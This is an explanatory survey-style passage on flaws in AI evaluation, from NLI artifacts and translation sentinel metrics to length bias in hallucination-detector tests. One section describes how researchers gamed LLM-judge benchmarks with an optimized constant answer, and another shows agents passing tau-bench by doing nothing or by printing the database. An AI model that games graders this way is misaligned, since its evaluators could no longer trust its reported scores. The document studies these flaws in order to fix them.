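The partial-input control became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets and found that a hypothesis-only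 model did significantly better than guessing the most common label on six.

Crowd workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the labels. For instance, they often produced a contradiction by adding a negation. Length was also a clue. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, meaning that the premise neither implied nor contradicted them, and about half of those with five or fewer tokens followed from the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same fault in inference data written by language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on such data did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's human-written ones, so the models may share habits.

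Benchmarks for judge models can leak their answers in a similar way. In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of an agent's run and names the step that caused the failure. This should require comparing steps, as when an agent declares a book ready to be placed after an earlier step reported that the book was not there. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found only 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

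The benchmark's makers had inserted these errors, and the inserted steps had recognizable wording. In ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning.

A partial-input baseline proves that the data contain a clue, but not that a particular judge uses it. To test the judges, Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after each error, which moved the clue and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points. They had originally scored at least 99.7%, which would have placed them about 41 points above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. The word-based classifier also lost 9.0 points, although it had no information about where the reasoning stopped, so distraction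 by the added text explains only a small part of the larger losses.

A partial-input baseline that scores at chance is less informative than one that scores above chance, because the dataset may still contain clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset. The researchers put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, choosing the words so that only the pair identified the label. A baseline that read one sentence did no better than chance on this dataset, while a model that read both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

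A baseline that is given only one answer from each pair can miss the effect of length in the same way. Suppose people always prefer the longer answer, and the two are usually close in length because the prompt determines how much there is to say. The length of one answer is then little help in predicting which is longer, so a length-only baseline will do little better than chance unless it is given both answers' lengths.

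### Sentinel metrics in translation

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks automatic metrics by their agreement with human ratings. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this ranking procedure in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* by adding three "sentinel" metrics to the 2023 ranking. They trained each one to predict human ratings from only one text: the source, the human reference translation, or the candidate translation being scored.

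A candidate-only metric deserves some credit because it can detect clumsy or ungrammatical writing, but it cannot detect whether the translation means the same as the source. One such metric still came 10th of 33 in the overall segment-level ranking, which scores metrics on individual passages. Its average score was 0.626, slightly above the 0.622 of both COMET and BLEURT-20, two established metrics.

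The source-only metric came fourth on Chinese-to-English, though it should have failed because it is not given the translation. It could do well because the ranking calculated one correlation over all translations of all sources. Most systems translate hard sources badly, so a metric can predict many of the ratings by detecting which sources are hard.

Suppose two systems translate an easy sentence and a hard one. People rate the translations of the easy sentence 95 and 90, and those of the hard one 60 and 70. A metric that uses only the source sentence predicts 92 for both translations of the easy sentence and 65 for both of the hard one. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.96, even though its scores don't show which system translated either sentence better.

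The remedy is to calculate a correlation separately for each source's translations and then average the results. The table shows the metrics' ranks on Chinese-to-English by both methods. Statistically tied metrics share a rank, so last place is 24th in the first column and 14th in the second.

| Metric | All translations together | Within each source |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-only | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only | 4 | 14 |
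| Reference-only | 5 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

Grouping by source necessarily puts the source-only and reference-only metrics last, because each gives the same score to every translation of a sentence. The change in the ranking of ordinary metrics is more important. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors and was not trained to imitate human ratings, moved from seventh to joint first. The faulty procedure had favored metrics trained on ratings, which could have learned to recognize hard sentences. Grouping also works much like matching by length, because translations of the same sentence tend to be similar in length.

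Perrella and colleagues suspect that the leading trained metrics use such shortcuts. Scores from XCOMET-Ensemble, which ranked first overall, correlated at 0.750 with those of the source-only metric but at only 0.650 with the human ratings. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the two metrics had similar designs and largely the same training data, and human ratings contain random error that lowers any correlation with them. Even a perfect metric would correlate with the difficulty of the source. Length provides more specific evidence. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of these perfect or nearly so. This fits the penalty on long passages that Zhang and colleagues found in other translation metrics.

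The researchers made another pair of sentinels by adding tiny random numbers to the scores of existing metrics. This noise contains no information about a translation, so it should never improve a metric's rank, but it can under pairwise accuracy, one of WMT's statistics. Pairwise accuracy checks whether a metric orders two translations of the same source as people do, and it gives credit for correctly predicting a tie. When people prefer one translation and the metric gives both the same score, the metric gets no credit. Noise breaks the tie at random, which gives the right order about half the time. After the researchers removed the pairs that people had scored equally, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original ranked second to last.

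*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) used the sentinels to compare ranking statistics on the following year's English-to-German data. It also proposed a new statistic, pairwise difference correlation. For every two translations of the same source, this statistic takes the difference between the metric's scores and the difference between the human scores, then calculates one correlation over all these pairs of differences. Unlike pairwise accuracy, it accounts for how much better people thought one translation was. The table gives each sentinel's rank among 26 metrics, where 25 means joint last.

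| Statistic | Source-only | Reference-only | Candidate-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correlation over all translations | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Average correlation within each source | 25 | 25 | 11 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Pairwise difference correlation | 25 | 25 | 16 |

The first row reproduces the 2024 finding on new data. The candidate-only column is harder to interpret because nobody knows what rank that metric should have. Fluency is part of translation quality, so sixth place could be correct if the other metrics are poor. DiIanni and Deutsch assume that the candidate-only metric should rank low, so its fall to 16th can't by itself prove that their statistic is better.

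They also ran something closer to a positive control, entering second and third rounds of human ratings into the 2023 English-to-German ranking as if they were metrics. The human ratings should rank highest. They ranked first and second by the new statistic, but fifth and eighth by pairwise accuracy. A single extreme score can distort the new statistic, though.

### The same answer to every prompt

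A null model is a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction, so it should win no comparisons and get the lowest grade. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered null models in three benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table compares their most successful null model with the best verified systems as of October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified system |
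|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, grade out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues had optimized the text to win, so these figures measure how vulnerable the benchmarks were to a deliberate attack. They are weak evidence about typical error, because an honest system is unlikely to produce such a text by accident. The researchers' simpler constant responses, which only praised themselves or asked for a high rating, are a better guide to typical error. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so the judge passed an ordinary negative control.

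The length correction raised the attack's win rate by 9.6 points because the constant answer was short. The attack did not depend on knowing the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented it. An operator could easily reject an entry whose answers are all identical, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could use language models to write less noticeable answers.

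A constant answer can score well without any attack if the scoring formula is lenient. Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, asks which agents in a group conversation were at fault. Its micro-F1 score combines precision, the share of accused agents who really were at fault, with recall, the share of faulty agents whom the judge accused:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

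An output that accuses every agent has a recall of 1. If a third of the agents are at fault, its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.50. On Aegis, accusing every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

However, when Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the constant answer scored 1.5%. The two tied on micro-F1 because of how that score is calculated, so someone who looked only at micro-F1 could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.1 had no ability as a judge.

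### Agents that do nothing

For an agent, taking no action is the equivalent of giving a constant answer. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that look up records and change bookings or orders. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognize this and refuse. An impossible task counted as a success if the database was unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would pass.

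An agent that returned nothing passed every impossible task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that it scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The GPT-4o agent could still be better than one that does nothing, despite its lower score. In 100 tasks with the same mix, 38 are impossible and 62 are possible. An agent that completes 35 of the possible tasks but wrongly changes the database in all the others scores 35%. An agent that completes none of them but leaves the database alone in 35 of the impossible tasks gets the same score, though only the first has shown any ability to do the job. Subtracting 38 from every score would still leave them tied, at −3. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would distinguish them, as long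 as a pass on an impossible task also required the agent to tell the customer that the request could not be met.

A second flaw in τ-bench rewarded excess text. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader checked only whether certain text from the database appeared in the reply, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. This is an extreme length bias, because adding text could never lower the score. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, had both flaws. Its text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and its judge model accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems in WebArena's grading raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, far less than in τ-bench's airline tasks.

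### Answers to the wrong question

The simplest way to test whether an evaluator uses the question is to remove it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models that score worked solutions to problems. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting all of the solution except the final answer. The paper concludes that the scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent and complete than on the question.

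A solution often repeats the facts of the problem, so even a careful human grader could spot many errors without seeing the question. Pairing the solution with a different question is a harder test, because a coherent solution to the wrong problem deserves no credit and an evaluator that reads the question has enough information to notice the mismatch.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the floor of common metrics, which is the score they give to unrelated text. They had five small open models answer questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and compared the answers with replies from the forum's users. To find the floor, they shuffled the answers so that each question was paired with an answer to a different one. The table covers 11,528 questions, with scores multiplied by 100.

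| Metric | Five models, right question | Average, wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3–86.6 | 84.3 |
| BLEU-1 | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, gives the real answers a score of 86 and answers to other questions about 84. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from being fluent English of the right general kind. Cosine similarity, which compares one overall representation of each text, gives much lower scores but a far larger gap between the two sets of answers. Three judge models also separated the two sets clearly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the relevance of the real answers between 4.1 and 4.6 on average, and that of the others about 1.2.

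Shuffling controls for length because both conditions use exactly the same answers, so a general preference for long answers cannot produce the gap. Length could still matter if the gap were wider for long answers than for short ones. Krishnappa and colleagues checked this with 210 regressions, one for each combination of 21 metrics, two ways of combining scores across replies, and five models. Each regression predicted a question's gap from the word counts of the answer and the forum replies. The median R² was 0.034, so length typically explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. It explained less than 10% in 85% of the regressions.

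Length had much more influence on which model appeared best. The models averaged between 12 and 33 words per answer, and BERTScore precision ranked them almost exactly from shortest to longest. Subtracting the estimated effect of word count reduced the largest difference between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. A metric can therefore give irrelevant answers low scores and still rank systems largely by length.

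The drop to 0.09 may overstate the effect of length, since the adjustment could also have removed real differences in quality between the terse and wordy models. The researchers had no independent measure of which model was best.

Wrong pairings are also an easy test, because a random AskReddit question is usually about a different topic and a metric can pass by matching topics alone. The reward-model protocol in *Poolwise* (2026) includes harder versions. It scores each response under random other prompts, under the most similar prompts in the collection, and under related prompts that ask for something different. One set of random prompts is within 10% of the original prompt's length, so a change in prompt length can't explain a lower score. The protocol also rewords the original prompt three times. The score should stay the same each time, which guards against a reward model that gives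 lower scores after any change to the prompt.

### Placebo explanations

The same shuffle can test whether an explanation helps its reader. An explanation written for a different case is like a placebo, because it has the usual length, tone and format but its details do not apply.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write plain-language explanations of 60 forecasts that a program had made of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then judged, as readers, whether the error in each forecast was small, medium, large or very large. Every reader saw the input data, a numerical breakdown of the forecast and the program's general accuracy, and only the explanation differed between conditions.

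| Explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another forecast | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

If the content of an explanation helped, accuracy should have been clearly higher with the right explanation than in the other two conditions. The differences were small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The estimated odds of a correct judgment were 1.24 times as high with the right explanation as with none (95% interval 0.68 to 2.28). Starting from an accuracy of 0.45, that interval corresponds very roughly to accuracies from 0.36 to 0.65.

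The figures are unstable. In another experiment in the study, with the same task, forecasts and supporting information, accuracy was 0.417 without an explanation and 0.392 with the right one. Compared with the placebo experiment, the direction of the difference reversed, and accuracy with the right explanation was almost 9 points lower.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the readers' confidence. Confidence was significantly higher with the right explanation than with none (p = 0.002). The placebo's effect just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two explanations was not significant (p = 0.12). These results are consistent with the conclusion, but also with a modest effect of content. The increases were small, at 0.14 and 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and were measured in two language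 models rather than people.

The lack of an accuracy benefit would mean little if the readers had ignored the explanations, but a further experiment suggests that they did not. The researchers corrupted the input data to make the forecasts unreliable, and had new explanations written that described the corrupted data as if it were normal. The readers identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one.

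## How did length distort tests of hallucination detectors?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, an error usually called hallucination. Researchers have built dozens of detectors to flag such answers, and test them by comparing their scores with automatic labels of which answers were wrong. In many of these tests, both the scores and the labels depended on answer length. They agreed partly for that reason, which made the detectors seem better at finding errors than they were.

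### The parts of the test

A typical detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, which should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. An automatic rule called a correctness function labels each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well the scores match the labels. AUROC is the probability that a random answer labeled wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a random answer labeled right. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that tends to give wrong answers lower uncertainty scores than right ones gets less than 0.5.

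Some detectors depend on length by construction. Sequence probability, one of the simplest, multiplies the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. If each token had a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.12. The longer answer looks much less certain, although every token had the same probability. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is 1.11 for both answers.

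Another popular detector, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is high if the model's probability is spread over many groups. Some versions calculate this spread from sequence probabilities, so length can affect them too.

### Correct answers labeled wrong

The most common correctness functions count shared words. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". All of the reference appears in the answer, so recall is 1, but only one of the answer's six words appears in the reference, so precision is 1/6. The F1 score combines the two:

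F1 = 2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

Researchers often count an answer as right if its F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, is at least 0.3. This rule can label a correct answer wrong because it is long. If the reference is "Paris", the bare answer "Paris" gets an F1 of 1, but a long sentence that correctly names Paris can score below 0.3.

A correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference answer scores 2 / (n + 1), so it fails the 0.3 threshold once it has six words. Several evaluations have used a threshold of 0.5, which such an answer fails at four words.

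*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of both kinds of labeling error. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence that named the author and gave the date, 1813. The reference was just "1813", so the F1 score was about 0.15. In the other example, a model answered "23 episodes" for a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, and the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words matched, so the answer scored 0.5 and passed the usual threshold despite being wrong.

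Using recall alone would remove the penalty for length, because extra words don't lower recall. But a model could then get full credit by listing several guesses, as long as one was right.

### A bias shared by the detector and the labels

Labeling errors don't necessarily ruin a comparison of detectors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when they do. Suppose first that the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, both among the answers that are truly right and among those that are truly wrong. Let a be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

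measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still ranks first as long as a + b is greater than 1.

The ranking is no longer reliable if the labeling errors are related to the detector's scores. For example, a correctness function might label every long answer as incorrect in a set of 50 short and 50 long answers, even though 60% of each group is correct.

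| Answers | Truly right | Truly wrong | Labeled right | Labeled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Long | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

A detector that uses only length, and treats long answers as more suspicious, has a true AUROC of 0.50 because right and wrong answers are equally likely to be long. Its measured AUROC is the probability that it rates a random answer labeled wrong as more suspicious than a random answer labeled right, with a tie counting as half. Every answer labeled right is short. In 50 of 70 cases the answer labeled wrong is long, so the detector rates it as more suspicious. In the other 20 cases both answers are short, so they tie. The measured AUROC is therefore (50 + 10) / 70, or 0.86.

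A useful detector might have a true AUROC of 0.80 and scores that don't depend on length. Of the 70 answers labeled wrong, 30 are actually right, and the detector can't distinguish those from the other right answers. Its measured AUROC is (40 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.50) / 70, or 0.67. The test therefore ranks the useless detector well above the useful one, and collecting more answers would not correct the ranking.

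A shared bias can also lower a detector's measured AUROC. A detector that rated short answers as more likely to be hallucinated would get 0.14 in this example, although its true AUROC is also 0.50.

Santilli and colleagues stress that features other than length can cause the same problem. Rare words, for instance, may make a model less certain and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference. A model that labels the answers could share a bias with a detector that prompts a model for its confidence, particularly if the same model does both.

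### The same answers with different labels

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters each, using questions from four datasets. They repeated the test with seven correctness functions. The answers and the detectors' scores stayed the same, so any change in the detectors' ranking had to come from the correctness labels.

The ranking changed considerably, especially for sequence probability, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained to predict correctness from a model's internal activity). The researchers also ran length-only baselines that scored each answer by its number of tokens or characters. These were competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from metrics that compare numerical representations of two texts, but ranked last when the labels came from judge models.

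Human ratings support the judge models' labels. Four people judged whether each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B meant the same as the reference. The correctness functions that agreed with them best were Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge, and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. Most word-overlap rules did poorly, and some showed no agreement with people because of a badly chosen threshold. On answers where all four people agreed, the F1 score depended heavily on length, while AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at any length.

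The prompted judge comes from the same family as the model that wrote the 450 answers, so it might have scored familiar text too leniently. This is less of a concern because AlignScore, which is not from that family, agreed with people about as well as the judge did.

### Scores that fell under better labels

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a similar comparison on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 4,150 from SQuAD and 3,842 from TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered the questions. The researchers labeled the answers once using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

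The two kinds of labels gave very different estimates of how often the models were right. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with ROUGE at 20.9% and the judge at 35.8%, probably because Mistral's answers then looked more like the references.

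The table shows AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt. Length-normalized entropy measures uncertainty over several sampled answers and divides by their lengths. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out a model's internal representations are.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length only | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
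| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Length alone beat all six detectors on both models with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy came first on both with judge labels. EigenScore and eRank, the detectors that lost the most, had correlations with length of 0.76 to 0.89. Semantic entropy's correlations were lower, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

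The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as readers would normally expect, gives 31%. Neither percentage conveys the loss very well, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

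The paper also contradicts itself about how ROUGE fails. Its discussion of a human check says that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The abstract and the results table show the opposite, with a recall of 0.957 and a precision of only 0.401. The table is more believable, because a rule that marks correct long answers as wrong will catch nearly all the false answers and raise many false alarms. The judge had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. The check used 200 answers, and the researchers deliberately included many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

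Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels is harder to explain. For Mistral, perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so longer answers generally looked more certain. Because ROUGE tends to label long answers as wrong, perplexity should have scored below 0.5. The researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector whose AUROC fell below 0.5. Of the AUROCs for prompts without examples, 16 lie between 0.50 and 0.55 and none lies below 0.50, which would be unlikely if no scores had been reversed. If some were, the two AUROCs behind the 45.9% drop may use perplexity in opposite directions, with high perplexity counted as a sign of hallucination in one and low perplexity in the other.

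### The repetition test

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. On NQ-Open, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The other two datasets showed the same pattern, even though repeating an answer should not make a detector better at finding errors.

The way word overlap is calculated may explain this result. After four repetitions, the answer "Paris" is five words long and still passes with an F1 of 0.33, while "In Paris" is ten words long and fails with 0.18. For questions with one-word references, the labels then mostly separate answers that were originally one word from longer ones, so a detector that tracks length will match them almost perfectly.

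### Why length came last in one paper and not in the other

Both papers found that length-only baselines perform much worse with judge labels. Length came last in the comparison by Santilli and colleagues, but in *The Illusion of Progress* it still beat three of the six detectors on Llama's answers and four on Mistral's.

The prompts probably account for some of this. Santilli and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence, so the answers must have been fairly similar in length. The other prompt was to answer as briefly as possible, and Mistral's answers ranged from a word or two to more than 100 tokens. When length can vary that much, a model may give just the name when it can answer the question and write much more when it can't. Rank also depends on the other methods in the comparison. An AUROC of 0.64 is enough to beat LogDet, which barely did better than chance.

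Refusals could also have contributed, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while a correct answer may be a single name. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included examples, so its refusals could have made length look useful. Refusals can't explain the result for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the model refused only 11 questions and length still had an AUROC of 0.729, behind only semantic entropy among the six detectors.

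The change in length's AUROC between ROUGE labels and judge labels gives a rough estimate of how much of length's success came from the ROUGE labels. For Mistral, length's average advantage over chance fell from 0.408 with ROUGE labels to 0.144 with judge labels, a drop of about two thirds. For Llama, it fell by about half. The remaining advantage may reflect a real tendency for wrong answers to be longer, unless the judge was biased against long answers. Padding experiments have more often found judges that favor long answers, which would have made length look less useful here.

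### When wrong answers really are longer

Human labels provide a better test of whether wrong answers are longer. RAGTruth is a collection of model outputs, such as summaries and answers based on a supplied text, in which people marked every passage that the text did not support. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 detectors on RAGTruth and three other datasets in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They sorted the RAGTruth outputs of Llama-2-13B into five bands by length, and found hallucinations in 27% of outputs in the shortest band and 85% in the longest. For this model, the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 detectors.

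These labels did not depend on word overlap, so the relationship between length and error is real. Length may still be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, because an output counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a longer output has more chances to contain one. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, a three-sentence output would be faulty 14% of the time and a 20-sentence output 64% of the time, even though their sentences were equally reliable.

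Within the length bands, the AUROC of the token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected. For outputs from Mistral-7B, the sequence-probability detector had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five bands, so it picked up something besides length. For both Llama models, its AUROC was near or below chance. Whether a detector adds information beyond length can therefore depend on the model.

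Differences between tasks can also make length look like a good detector. In *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), six models that accept images answered three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays. A statistical model that predicted hallucination from length, question type, case complexity and the answering model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 when it used length alone. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

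But the type of question affects both length and the hallucination rate. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.1 and, for all six models, the AUROC of length within each type of question.

| Question | Characters, GPT-5.1 | Hallucination rate, GPT-5.1 | AUROC of length, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this finding present? | 339 | 29.8% | 0.449 |
| Describe all findings | 2,084 | 86.9% | 0.645 |
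| Give a differential diagnosis | 2,752 | 96.5% | 0.789 |

Length predicts hallucination well overall partly because it indicates the type of question. Among yes-or-no questions alone, length predicted hallucination slightly worse than chance. Adding question type to the statistical model improved it very little because length already contained most of that information. The small difference between 0.843 and 0.858 therefore shows that the other variables add little to length, but not that longer answers to the same question are more likely to contain hallucinations.

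Even the 0.789 for differential diagnoses seems to come mostly from differences between the six models. One model, BiomedCLIP, only lists findings from a fixed set, so its outputs averaged 128 characters, while the others averaged at least 1,399. It hallucinated in 79.1% of these cases, compared with 96.5–98.8% for the others. By these figures, BiomedCLIP produced about two thirds of the outputs without hallucinations. A predictor based only on whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

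Length can be a strong predictor even when answers are very short. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can distinguish questions with a problem in the image from clean versions of the same questions. No answer could exceed 20 tokens, but for the model Gemma 4 12B, the number of words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. To control strictly for length, the benchmark calculates AUROC among pairs of answers with identical lengths, calculates it again after subtracting the trend with length, and keeps the lower figure.

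### Detectors that pass a length check

Some newer detectors still perform well when researchers control for length. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure only how certain a model is about the first meaningful token of its answer. Later tokens don't enter the calculation, so the score doesn't depend directly on length the way sequence probability does. It could still correlate with length, because a model that is unsure may write a longer answer.

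To check this, they calculated the correlation between first-token confidence and length, then the partial correlation controlling for whether the answer was correct. The partial correlation measures whether confidence still varies with length among equally correct answers.

| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | Controlling for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
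| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The link between length and confidence almost disappears on PopQA, but some of it remains on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral. The strongest raw correlation is −0.25, so length accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in confidence and is unlikely to explain the detector's average AUROC of 0.82. Gabriel and Wang did not report a length-only baseline, which would have made the comparison more direct.

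Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, used length bands to check a detector for agents. An agent calling a tool to book a flight, for example, may invent a date the user never gave. Their detector is a small add-on to the agent's own model that reads its internal activity and identifies the invented detail. They compared it with a separate judge model trained on the same examples.

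| Length of the call (characters) | Share of faulty calls | AUROC, detector | AUROC, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Longer calls were more often faulty, so length alone would have predicted some of the faults. But the detector's AUROC was above 0.95 in every length band, so length can explain little of its performance. The last band is very wide, and the AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of calls, though with only 31 calls in that group, the fall could be due to chance. The detector's mistakes were almost unrelated to the length of the call, while the judge's had a weak correlation of 0.17 with the length of the details in the call.

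Length is a particular problem with reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, because the traces for wrong answers are often longer. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) averages one part of its uncertainty score over the trace and reads the other at a single point at the end, so that a longer trace does not automatically raise the score. Its detector beat established ones both with and without a control for length. Reporting both results is sensible because someone who wants to catch errors can reasonably use length if wrong answers really are longer, but only the controlled result shows whether a detector has found anything else.

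A test that successfully controls for length can still be unrealistic in other ways. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested whether perplexity could detect hallucinations in answers based on retrieved passages. They created the wrong answers by having a model insert an unsupported detail, such as a false date, and then matched right and wrong answers within word-count bands. After matching, a length-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.500–0.530 across four models and two datasets, while perplexity had 0.81–0.91, so perplexity detected something other than length.

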